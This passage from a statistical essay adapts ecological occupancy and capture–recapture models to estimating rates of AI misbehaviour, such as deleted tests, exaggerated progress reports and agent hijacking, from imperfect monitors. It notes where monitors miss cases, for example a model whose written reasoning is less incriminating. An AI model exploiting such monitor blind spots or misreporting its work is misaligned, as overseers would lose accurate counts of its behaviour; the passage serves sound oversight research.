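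Prediction-powered inference fails badly if the analyst labels a set that already contains many known cases and treats it as a random sample. If half the labeled sessions were real cases, the average difference would be about +20 percentage points, and the estimated prevalence would be 20% instead of 0.1%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would still give 0.1%, because it uses sensitivity measured only among real cases and specificity measured only among sessions without the behavior, so the balance between the two groups doesn't matter.

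### Which method does better with language-model judges?

Researchers disagree about which correction to recommend. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favor Rogan–Gladen. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, estimated its error rates from a random 10% of the votes, and used those rates to correct the win rate calculated from its verdicts on the rest. They repeated this 100 times for each of six models. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

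Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) favor PPI++ in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, with a random labeled sample, even the original prediction-powered method has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models, again labeling 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. A win rate must lie between 0 and 100%, so an interval as wide as Rogan–Gladen's rules out few possible values. Much of the gap arises because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which was estimated at only 0.14 to 0.46 for these weak judges.

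These results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues assume that the labeled sample has the same prevalence as the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when it differs, by simulating data with a true rate of 50% and varying the rate in the labeled set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but the prediction-powered method became biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also found Rogan–Gladen less biased than the paper's own method. As the share of positives in the labeled set ranged from 30% to 70%, Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's method was off by as much as 14 points.

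PPI++ is the better choice when the labeled cases are a random sample of the same model's traffic. Rogan–Gladen is better when someone has enriched the labeled set with real cases without recording how, provided the detector's error rates are the same in that set as in the traffic. The uncorrected rate is accurate enough if the false alarm rate is tiny compared with the flagged rate and the detector misses few cases.

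Sometimes it is better to have humans count the behavior directly than to use a judge. Lee and colleagues compared Rogan–Gladen with a human count that used the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena gave a lower variance than the human count, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Their condition for Rogan–Gladen to have the lower variance is much harder to meet when the behavior is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen has a lower variance than a human count of the same number of random sessions only if the judge falsely flags no more than about one in 8,000 sessions without the behavior.

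These experiments mostly concern common events. Chen and colleagues simulated rates from 10% to 90%, and Chatbot Arena win rates are often near 50%. The ranking of the methods probably holds for rare behavior, since it follows from the variance formulas. But intervals calculated from two or three positives are unlikely to be as reliable as those in the experiments.

### A detector that catches one case in five

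A corrected count also rests on few detections when the detector misses most cases. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. In one batch of test conversations, people found nine recurring faults, and the automatic quality check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged nothing. The catch rate across several batches combined was about 18%.

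A flagged rate of 10% would imply a prevalence between 29% and 56% if the catch rate is 18% to 22%. The exact figure depends on the specificity, which nobody had measured. The catch rate also only roughly approximates sensitivity, because it counts kinds of fault rather than conversations. When the flagged rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, however many cases the detector missed.

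The rate was low because the automatic check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The check did not use the verdicts of the language-model judge, which had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Correcting the check's output with the judge's sensitivity would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate. The error rates have to be measured on the complete procedure that produced the flags.

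### Do measured error rates carry over?

The Rogan–Gladen estimator works even if prevalence differs between the labeled set and the traffic, but only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. That is often doubtful, because some innocent sessions look more suspicious than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs and 38.7% of harmless runs that were hard to distinguish from attacks. Its specificity was therefore 0.88 on the first group and 0.61 on the second.

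Suppose the detector catches 80% of attacks, 2% of runs contain an attack, and a quarter of the harmless runs are of the difficult kind. A team that measured specificity only on ordinary runs would get a corrected prevalence of about 12%, six times the true figure, because the correction would remove only some of the false alarms and count the rest as attacks.

Error rates also change with the subject. Ravikumar's judge was wrong about 2.3% of the labeled films but 21.8% of the toys, so applying the film error rates to toys would make little sense, even with the same judge and instructions.

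Correcting a judge's scores can make a comparison between AI models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to exam questions, using one set of labels to correct the judge's scores for both. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points behind). The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did much better on Qwen's (J = 0.38).

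Labeling each model's answers separately removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ identified the correct leader but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but this check can still miss a misleading correction. In mathematics, the difference in J was not clearly distinguishable from zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma well behind when the models were practically tied.

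The same risk applies to monitors for misbehavior. A sensitivity measured on GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior may well be too high for GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is less incriminating. Correcting both models' counts with Sol's error rates would then make Astra look safer than it is.

One safeguard is to measure errors on a sample from the same traffic, as Pinterest does. Another is to measure them separately for each model or type of task, then correct each group before combining them. Both are difficult when positives are scarce, but specificity needs more care than sensitivity. An error in sensitivity rescales the estimate. If the true sensitivity is 0.4 and the team uses 0.6, the estimate is a third too low. A small error in specificity can triple the estimate or turn it negative. It therefore makes sense to measure specificity on recent random traffic, where nearly every session lacks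 the behavior, and sensitivity on real cases, even if they come from less representative sources.

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. When two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Zhang and colleagues judged that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. For rare behaviors, reviewers' false alarms do even more damage than their misses. If reviewers wrongly flag one in 1,000 sessions that don't contain the behavior, a behavior with a prevalence of 0.1% will seem to occur in 0.2% of the sessions they read. A correction based on a large random sample of their labels would also come out near 0.2%, because it estimates the share of sessions the reviewers would have flagged if they had read them all.

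## The case for estimating detection from repeated surveys

The corrections described so far need people who can tell which sessions really contain the behavior. Ecologists seldom have an equivalent reference for the species they survey. Hearing a toad at a pond shows that toads are there, but hearing nothing is much weaker evidence that they are absent, because toads are silent on some nights and listeners miss some calls. Counting only the ponds where somebody heard a toad therefore underestimates how many ponds have toads, and there is no list of the true toad ponds to show by how much.

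*Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) and *Improving precision and reducing bias in biological surveys* (Tyre, Tenhumberg and colleagues, 2003) propose nearly the same solution, which is to search the same places several times. Researchers can then estimate how often a search fails from the pattern of hits and misses, without establishing the truth by other means.

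In this approach, a site is a place that either has the species or does not, and a survey is one attempt to detect it there. Occupancy, ψ (psi), is the probability that a site has the species. The detection probability, p, is the probability that one survey of an occupied site records it. Occupancy corresponds to prevalence in the earlier sections, and p to sensitivity.

### Toads and peepers in Maryland

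MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on records from FrogwatchUSA, a volunteer program. In 2000, volunteers visited 32 wetlands around Washington and Baltimore after sundown, listened for three minutes and noted which frogs and toads were calling. For each species, the researchers kept only the visits between the first and last dates on which anyone heard it, so that a silent visit after the calling season wouldn't count as a failure to detect. Three sites had no visits in that period, which left 29.

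| Species | Sites where volunteers heard it | Raw share | Estimated occupancy | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| American toad | 10 of 29 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Spring peeper | 24 of 29 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

The sites averaged about nine visits for each species. That was enough to find peepers almost everywhere they lived, but it seems to have missed toads at about four sites. The number of visits varied widely, and in the toad data one site had 58 while another had two.

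The toad estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.24 to 0.74. That interval includes the raw share, so these data alone are weak evidence that the volunteers missed many toads. The volunteers also chose the sites themselves, so the estimate of 0.49 may not hold for other wetlands in Maryland.

### From detection histories to a likelihood

The data for each site form a detection history, a row of ones and zeros with one digit per survey. Take a site with history 010, where only the second of three surveys found the species. For this to happen, the site must be occupied, the first survey must miss, the second must succeed and the third must miss. Multiplying the four probabilities gives

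P(010) = ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p).

The history 000 can arise in two ways. Either the species was there and all three surveys missed it, or it was not there at all:

P(000) = ψ(1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ).

With ψ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, these probabilities are 1.5% and 93.4%. Multiplying the probabilities of all the sites' histories gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data set for a given ψ and p. Fitting the model means finding the ψ and p that maximize the likelihood.

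MacKenzie and colleagues adapted this from mark–recapture, in which researchers catch animals, mark them, release them and see how many they catch again. Those researchers don't know how many animals were never caught, whereas researchers doing an occupancy survey know how many sites had no detections and have to estimate how many of those sites hold the species.

The likelihood also allows for missed visits. If nobody visited a site on the third occasion, the third factor drops out. This mattered for the wetlands, where about 90% of possible combinations of site and date had no visit. In the 2002 simulations, leaving out 20% of visits at random raised the standard error of ψ by 11% on average.

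### Why one survey is not enough

With a single survey per site, the chance of detecting a species at a site is ψ × p, where ψ is the probability that the species lives there and p is the probability that a survey detects it if it does. Suppose surveyors find a species at 30 of 1,000 sites. It could live at 30 sites and always be detected, at 100 sites with a 30% chance of detection, or at 300 sites with a 10% chance. All three would produce 30 detections on average. Surveying more sites would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate ψ from p, so neither is identifiable from such data.

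A repeat survey can distinguish these explanations. Of the 30 sites where the first survey found the species, the repeat should find it again at all 30 under the first explanation, about 9 under the second and about 3 under the third. The fraction of those 30 sites with a repeat detection estimates p, and dividing the single-survey detection rate by p gives an estimate of ψ. If p is constant, two surveys are just enough to estimate both. A third allows a limited check of whether the model fits.

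Some ecologists dispute that repeats are necessary. Lele, Moreno and Bayne (2012) argued in *Dealing with detection error in site occupancy surveys* that a single survey can suffice if researchers have information about conditions that affect occupancy and detection, such as habitat and weather. This would save money and make old records without repeats usable. But the same single-survey data can fit very different occupancy rates. Suppose that toads are easier to hear on warm evenings, and that the share of ponds with a detection rises with temperature until it levels off at 40%. Occupancy is 40% if surveys on the warmest evenings detect toads at every occupied pond, but 80% if they miss half of the occupied ponds.

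The single-survey estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the detection curve that we cannot check with the data. *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015) defended the approach but conceded that earlier papers should have stated which models it works for. Repeating only some of the surveys may be a good compromise. *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (2025) describes simulations by Doser and Stoudt in which repeat visits to about 10% of sites removed the dependence on exact assumptions, though it calls their scenario very optimistic.

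### A worked fit

Suppose surveyors look for a species at 1,000 sites, visiting each site three times. They detect it once at 44 sites, twice at 19 and all three times at 3. That makes 91 detections at 66 sites, so the raw share of sites with at least one detection is 6.6%.

Dividing the 91 detections by the 198 surveys of those 66 sites gives 0.46, which overestimates p because the calculation includes only sites with at least one detection. Including the occupied sites where all three surveys failed would lower the average, but nobody knows which sites those are.

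Karavarsamis and Huggins (2018), in *Two-stage approaches to the analysis of occupancy data I*, show how to allow for this selection and fit the model in two steps. An occupied site has 3p detections on average, and its chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)³. Among sites with at least one detection, the average number is therefore 3p / [1 − (1 − p)³]. The observed average is 91/66, or 1.38. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives

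3 / (3 − 3p + p²) = 91/66,

a quadratic equation whose solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.31. The chance of detecting the species at least once at an occupied site is then about 0.67. The second step divides the raw share by that chance:

ψ = 0.066 / 0.67 ≈ 0.099.

The fit gives an estimate of about 99 occupied sites, including 33 where the surveyors missed the species. The next table shows why it gives these values. Each row is a hypothetical case in which surveyors would be expected to find the species at 66 sites, but the cases differ in how often they would find it again at the same site.

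| Occupied sites | p | Detected once | Detected twice | Detected three times |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 | 0.61 | 19 | 31 | 16 |
| 99 | 0.31 | 44 | 19 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 57 | 8 | 0.4 |

If only 70 sites were occupied, detection would have to be easy, and many more sites would have had two or three detections than actually did. If 200 were occupied, detection would have to be hard, and fewer sites would have had repeat detections than actually did.

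The estimated occupancy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 13%. Treating the raw share as the true occupancy would give an estimate of 6.6%, with an interval of about 5% to 8%. That interval is narrower only because it ignores the uncertainty about missed sites, and it does not contain the model's estimate.

In a simulation, unlike a real survey, the true share of occupied sites is known. In *Occupancy models in R*, Nicvert (2026) simulated 100 sites with about three visits each and a detection probability of 0.4. The species was present at 73% of the sites and detected at 51%. The occupancy model estimated that it was present at 73.7%, but the standard error was 8 points, so the close match was partly luck.

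### When there are too few repeats

The model can also fail badly on small data sets. *Introduction to Occupancy Models* (Roos, 2025) uses an invented example in which ten sites are each surveyed three times for elephants. Three sites have one detection each, and the others have none. As a rough first guess for teaching, Roos puts p at about 30%, since each of those three sites had one detection in three surveys.

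The full likelihood gives a very different answer. No site had a second detection, which is what one would expect if elephants were everywhere and very hard to see. The best fit is therefore ψ = 1 and p = 0.1, meaning that all ten sites have elephants. Few people would believe this, and the likelihood is only slightly lower for much smaller values of ψ. Three sightings are too few to distinguish a common animal that is hard to see from a rarer one that is easier to see.

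MacKenzie and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 20 to 60 sites. The estimates were reasonably unbiased with at least five surveys and a detection probability of 0.3 or more. With two surveys, the detection probability had to be at least 0.5. When detection was less likely, the estimated occupancy sometimes rose to 1, and its estimated standard error then became very small, which made a poor estimate look precise. They advise distrusting an occupancy estimate near 1 when the detection probability is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven surveys.

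Surveying more sites helps, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Karavarsamis and Huggins simulated 1,000 sites with five surveys each, a true occupancy of 0.4 and a detection probability of only 0.05. The typical estimate was 0.41, but its standard error was 0.12.

These simulations all concern fairly common species. The lowest occupancy MacKenzie and colleagues simulated was 0.5. With a rare species, most sites have no detections, and the estimate of p depends on the few that do. Tyre and colleagues had this problem with stream frogs in Queensland. They wanted to compare two survey methods at 21 sites, but 12 of the 14 species had too few detections with one or both methods to give usable estimates.

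### What a site with no detections may still hold

The fitted model also gives the probability that the species is present at a site where every survey failed to find it. This is the first part of P(000) as a share of the whole:

P(occupied | 000) = ψ(1 − p)³ / [ψ(1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)].

For ψ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the probability of presence after three surveys without a detection is 0.0343/0.9343, or about 3.7%, down from 10% before any survey. It would take seven such surveys in total to bring it below 1%.

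A 3.7% chance of presence is small at any one site, but across the 934 sites with no detections in the worked example, it adds up to the 33 missed sites. For a common species, three failures to detect it are much weaker evidence of absence. If ψ were 0.8, the probability of presence after three failures would still be 58%.

People who know a species well can still overestimate how reliably they find it. Tyre and colleagues studied small crustaceans in desert springs in central Australia, where earlier work had suggested that a single sample would miss a species less than 10% of the time. They took repeated samples from the same springs on the same day and found that this was true for only one of the three species, an isopod. A single sample missed amphipods 34% of the time and ostracods 28% of the time. It would take five samples to reduce the chance of missing amphipods in an occupied spring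 to below 1%.

### What the model assumes

The arithmetic depends on four main assumptions. *Modeling complex species-environment relationships through spatially-varying coefficient occupancy models* (2023) states three: a site's true state doesn't change between surveys, the surveys are independent given that state, and there are no false positives. The fourth is that the model accounts for all variation in p.

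The first assumption, closure, lets an analyst read the zeros in 010 as misses. If the toads arrived after the first survey and left before the third, those zeros were correct. In *Marsh bird occupancy of wetlands managed for waterfowl in the Midwestern USA*, detections fell with each visit over a six-week survey period, probably because migrating birds were moving on. According to the paper, treating the later zeros as misses would make p too low and ψ too high. The researchers instead compared several points within each site during the same survey period. This avoided the migration problem, but they had to assume that a species present at one point was present at all of them.

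Closure is less strict for animals that move in and out of a site at random. Tyre and colleagues count a site as occupied if it is part of an animal's home range during the season, even if the animal is elsewhere during a survey. The detection probability, p, then includes the chance that the animal is at the site. If it is there half the time and surveyors see it 60% of the time when it is, p is 0.3. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction when a species is detected imperfectly* extended the model to changes between seasons or years by estimating how often sites gain and lose a species.

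Multiplying the probabilities of separate surveys assumes that the surveys are independent. This assumption fails if an observer who has found a rare bird at a site listens harder for it on the next visit. Repeat detections then become too frequent, so the estimate of p is too high and the estimate of ψ is too low. If the second survey always copied the result of the first, every site would have history 11 or 00. The fit would give p = 1 and would not correct for missed sites, however many both surveys missed.

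A study of growling grass frogs shows a possible sign of such dependence. Surveyors visited 27 sites four times each and found the frog at 15. Karavarsamis and Huggins estimated the detection probability p at 0.78 using all the surveys, but at 0.89 using only those after a site's first detection. They suggest that the first detection may be harder than later ones. The occupancy estimate was 0.56 either way, because four surveys with a detection probability near 0.8 would almost never all miss the frog at an occupied site.

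The model assumes no false alarms, so it treats a single detection as proof that a site is occupied. Tyre and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable because trained observers seldom misidentify an animal and usually leave out doubtful sightings. If it is wrong, each false detection both counts an empty site as occupied and makes the other surveys there look like misses. In a survey like the worked example, with true values of ψ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, a false alarm in 1% of surveys of empty sites would raise the estimated occupancy to about 17%. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, proposed a version that allows for false detections.

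Finally, sites with detections can be used to estimate p at the other sites only if p is the same at both, apart from differences that the model includes. If the species is much harder to detect at some sites, those sites rarely produce detections and have little influence on the estimate of p, so the model usually overestimates p and underestimates occupancy. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) compares two landscapes. In one, birds occupy 50% of sites and p is 0.8 everywhere. In the other, they occupy 80%, but p is close to 1 at many sites and close to 0 at many others, depending on how near the birds' territories are to the observer.

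| Share of sites with | No detections | One detection | Two detections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% occupied, equal detection | 52% | 16% | 32% |
| 80% occupied, unequal detection | 51% | 18% | 31% |

After two surveys, the landscapes are almost impossible to tell apart, and the basic model estimates the second's occupancy at 52%. The difference is clear after ten surveys, because a constant p cannot produce both so many sites with nearly all hits and so many with nearly all misses. Extra surveys therefore help researchers notice the problem even when they don't correct the estimate, which in this case is still only 64% under the basic model.

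### Letting occupancy and detection vary

Some differences between sites and surveys are easy to record, and the model can include them as covariates. It does so through two logistic regressions, one for occupancy and one for detection:

log[ψᵢ / (1 − ψᵢ)] = β₀ + β₁xᵢ

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = α₀ + α₁wᵢⱼ

Here i labels the site and j the survey, x might be the type of wetland, and w might be the air temperature. The left-hand sides are log odds, which can take any value, so the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Closure requires ψ to be constant during the study, so only things that stay fixed during that time can affect it, but p can change from one survey to the next.

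Suppose p is 0.3 on a cold evening and warmth triples the odds of detection. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, which makes p about 0.56 on a warm evening. Three silent visits on warm evenings are therefore much stronger evidence of absence than three on cold ones. With ψ = 0.1, the probability that toads are present after three silent visits is 0.9% if the evenings were warm and 3.7% if they were cold.

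For the peepers, MacKenzie and colleagues found that models that let detection vary with temperature fitted far better than those that did not. The best model estimated that peepers occupied 77% of ponds and lakes and 100% of swamps, marshes and wet meadows. Volunteers had heard peepers at every swamp, marsh and wet meadow in the survey. Overall occupancy was estimated at 84% or 85% in every model.

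Covariates matter more for comparisons between habitats. Suppose a bird occupies 40% of both open and wooded sites, but one survey detects it 60% of the time in the open and 30% in the woods. The survey will then find the bird at 24% of open sites and 12% of wooded ones, and the bird will seem to prefer open country when it has no preference. MacKenzie and Royle (2006) warn that such errors can be severe when detection is related to occupancy. Missed detections can also hide a real preference. In simulations by Tyre and colleagues, surveys that missed the species 20% to 60% of the time made strong habitat effects look weaker. The occupancy model with three surveys per site removed this bias.

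Repeated surveys require more fieldwork, and Tyre and colleagues estimate that correcting for missed detections may take up to six times the usual survey effort, which they call "simply enormous" and probably unrealistic for permanent monitoring. They still recommend repeating surveys at some of the sites in any study of this kind. MacKenzie and colleagues point out that repeats can add little effort when most of the work is in getting to a site, since two volunteers, or one volunteer listening twice, can survey a pond twice in one night.

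## Applying the occupancy model to AI logs

Repeat surveys take much less work with AI logs than in ecology. Ecologists have to go back to the pond, but a company can run a second detector over a stored session at any time, or have the model answer the same message again. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an occupancy model fitted to AI logs, so the rest of this section works through a proposal that combines methods from ecology with related work on AI.

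### What exists already

In the nearest published work, Theodoro compared several incomplete logs of an AI agent to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. This estimate covers missing log entries, not misbehavior that a detector overlooked. Theodoro cites two other projects from 2026. One estimated how much a language model's security audit had missed. The other used several language-model judges to count labeling errors, and its intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count.

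Ecologists have fitted occupancy models to the output of AI detectors. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) does this for sound recordings and camera traps, and uses the model to choose which records experts should check. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) used ecologists' population estimators to score machine-written text against a reference set.

To use the model on AI logs, a team must decide what replaces the pond and what counts as a visit. At least three choices are reasonable, and each gives ψ a different meaning.

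| Site | Surveys | What ψ measures | Does closure hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded session | Different detectors reading it | Share of sessions with the behavior | Yes |
| A conversation opening | New replies to that opening | Share of openings that can lead to the behavior | Yes, for one model in one setup |
| A user, customer or task type | Weeks | Share of users, customers or task types affected | Only between model updates |

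### Several detectors reading one session

Closure holds when the site is a stored session, because a deleted test stays in the record, whereas a toad can leave a pond between surveys. ψ is then the prevalence defined earlier, at least for behavior visible in the record. Detectors differ in sensitivity, so each needs its own p.

Suppose detectors A and B read the same 100,000 sessions, and people check every flag and discard the false alarms. A has 60 confirmed cases, B has 50, and 30 cases are on both lists. A caught 30 of B's 50 cases, or 60%. If A caught the same share of all cases, its 60 cases are 60% of the total, so the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 80 different cases, which leaves an estimated 20 that both detectors missed.

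For lists of n₁ and n₂ cases with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The Danish biologist C.G. Johannes Petersen used the idea on plaice in 1896, and software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed. An occupancy model with a separate p for each detector gives the same answer here, ψ = 100/100,000, or 0.1%.

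Chapman's formula, a common adjustment for small samples, estimates a total of 99 cases, with a 95% interval of about 84 to 115. That interval applies only to these sessions. The rate in the wider traffic is less certain because another 100,000 sessions would contain a different number of cases. Allowing for this widens the interval to about 75 to 124 per 100,000. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) makes the same distinction between a rate and a fixed total. It also points out that knowing which defects both inspectors found should make the estimate more precise, so a team should save each detector's result for each session, not just the total it flagged.

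With a tenth as many cases, one session can change the estimated total a lot. Lists of 6 and 5 cases imply a total of 10 if they share 3 cases, 15 if they share 2, and 7.5 if they share 4.

People have to confirm the cases first because false alarms inflate the estimate. At a specificity of 0.999, each detector would raise about 100 false alarms in 100,000 sessions. If the detectors seldom raise them on the same sessions, the lists grow to 160 and 150 while the overlap stays at 30, and the estimated total rises from 100 to 800. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about computer-checked mathematics, gives the exact rule for a simple case. If one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision. Removing the false alarms in the example means reading 280 flagged sessions instead of all 100,000.

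*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied the two-list estimate to real text. A keyword search and a semantic classifier each searched 2,000 randomly chosen betting markets for references to African or Latin American countries. The keyword search found 49, the classifier found 56, and 30 were on both lists. Chapman's formula gave a total of about 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. But the researchers reviewed the 26 markets that only the classifier had found, and 24 were about sports or out of scope. Removing only those 24 would lower the estimate to about 52.

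Much of the apparent shortfall thus came from disagreement about what should count. The same could happen with AI logs. If one detector flags every exaggerated progress report and another flags only blatant lies, cases found by only one of them are not necessarily misses by the other. All the detectors, and the people who confirm their flags, need the same written rule for what counts.

### Choosing detectors that fail differently

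The estimate also assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, but language-model judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that they repeated another model's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. Shared misses make the estimated total too low, as they do in dependent surveys of a pond.

Detectors that specialize cause the opposite error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes an earlier experiment that searched for citations by label and, separately, by name. An author needs only one of the two to cite something, so each search tended to miss links that the other found, which inflated the estimate. The same might happen with two monitors if one reads only a model's reasoning and the other reads only its actions.

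An analyst with only two detectors cannot check for either problem. Each session is flagged by both detectors, by A alone, by B alone or by neither. The counts in these four groups provide three independent numbers, and estimating ψ and the two sensitivities uses all three. Three detectors provide seven independent numbers for four unknowns, which leaves three to estimate how strongly each pair of detectors agrees. The analyst must still make an assumption about how often all three detectors miss the same case, because those cases look the same in the data as sessions without the behavior.

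Theodoro's experiments suggest that the kind of evidence matters more than the number of lists. In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that delivered two activity logs. The outages affected both logs at once. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, such as which entries existed at the end, raised that count to 269. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as failures would make the result 269 of 300.

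The final state and the logs missed different actions. An outage could keep an action out of the logs without erasing its effect on the system, but a later action could undo that effect. To get detectors that also miss different cases, a team looking for deleted tests could have a language model read the transcript and a simple script compare the test files before and after the session.

Detectors that use different evidence are not necessarily independent. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more entries for actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have seen the problem from the results.

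### What agreement with employee reports shows

Several monitors, including older models, read each run of OpenAI's internal coding agents, according to one of the researchers behind the monitoring system. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the company had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. OpenAI could fit an occupancy model if it has kept each monitor's separate verdicts, but the total number of alerts is not enough.

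OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. The employees' reports are in effect a second list. If all their cases are also on the monitor's list, then m = n₂, the estimated total equals n₁, and the monitor seems to have missed no cases.

How much this shows depends partly on the number of reports. A monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. If a monitor caught all of 100 reported cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate for such cases.

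The two-list estimate depends even more on what employees can see. Suppose agents misbehave in 200 runs. In 100 of them the damage is obvious, such as a missing folder, and in the other 100 it is subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious cases and 30 of the subtle ones, while employees report 20 obvious cases and no subtle ones. Because the monitor flagged everything that employees reported, the two-list estimate is 130 cases, which leaves out the 70 subtle cases the monitor missed. Agreement with employees is good evidence that a monitor catches the sort of behavior employees notice, but very weak evidence that it catches the rest.

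### Several replies to one opening

The site can also be a conversation opening, meaning everything up to and including a user's message. The surveys are then repeated replies by the same model to that opening. Deployment simulation, described earlier, already generates new replies to real openings, so a team could generate ten replies to each opening instead of one. Closure holds as long as the model, its standing instructions and its tools stay the same. The replies are also independent draws, which ecologists usually can't assume about their surveys.

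A reply with no flag can mean either that the model behaved well that time or that it misbehaved and the detector missed it. The p in the occupancy model combines these two possibilities.

Birdwatchers have the same difficulty, because even an excellent observer may miss a quail that stays silent during a survey. *Factors affecting availability for detection*, a study of northern bobwhite quail, separates the probability that a bird in the area is available for detection, for example because it is calling, from the probability that an observer then detects it. Ecologists call the first probability availability, and some call the second perceptibility.

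*Fast Bayesian inference for large occupancy data sets, using the Polya-Gamma scheme* (2021) fitted an occupancy model to butterfly records and found extremely low detection probabilities outside the summer months. The model counted sites as occupied all year, so the detection probability p included the chance that any butterflies were flying, as well as observers' ability to spot them.

For AI replies, availability (θ) is the chance that the model misbehaves in one reply to an opening that can lead to the behavior. Perceptibility (d) is the detector's sensitivity, the chance that it flags a reply in which the model misbehaved. The detection probability is p = θ × d. In the table, 2% of openings can lead to the behavior, and p is 0.06 in every row.

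| Availability θ | Perceptibility d | p | Share of all replies with the behavior |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.12% |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.20% |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.40% |

If one detector reads each reply once, all three rows predict exactly the same data, however many replies the team generates, even though the model misbehaves more than three times as often in the last row as in the first. *Partitioning Detectability Components in Populations Subject to Within-Season Temporary Emigration* describes the same problem in animal counts, where researchers can report only the product of availability and detection unless they have data that help explain each one.

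### Reading each reply more than once

A second reading separates the two. Once people have confirmed misbehavior in a flagged reply, any detector that leaves that reply unflagged has missed a real case. A second, independent detector with the same sensitivity would flag all of these confirmed replies in the first row of the table, 60% in the second and 30% in the third.

Nichols, Bailey and colleagues (2008) developed a model for data of this kind in *Multi-scale occupancy estimation and modelling using multiple detection methods*. Each of their wildlife stations had several devices, such as cameras and hair traps, and the model allows for animals that used the area but were not near the station on a given occasion. Applied to AI, the model has three levels: the opening, the reply and the reading.

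Take one opening with two replies, each read by two detectors with the same sensitivity. The history 10 00 means that only the first detector flagged the first reply and neither flagged the second. Its probability is

P(10 00) = ψ × θd(1 − d) × [(1 − θ) + θ(1 − d)²].

The opening must be able to lead to the behavior (ψ). The model must misbehave in the first reply, where one detector catches it and the other misses it. The square brackets contain the two possible reasons neither detector flagged the second reply. Either the model behaved well, or it misbehaved and both detectors missed it. With θ = 0.1 and d = 0.6, these terms are 0.9 and 0.016, so the model almost certainly behaved well in the second reply.

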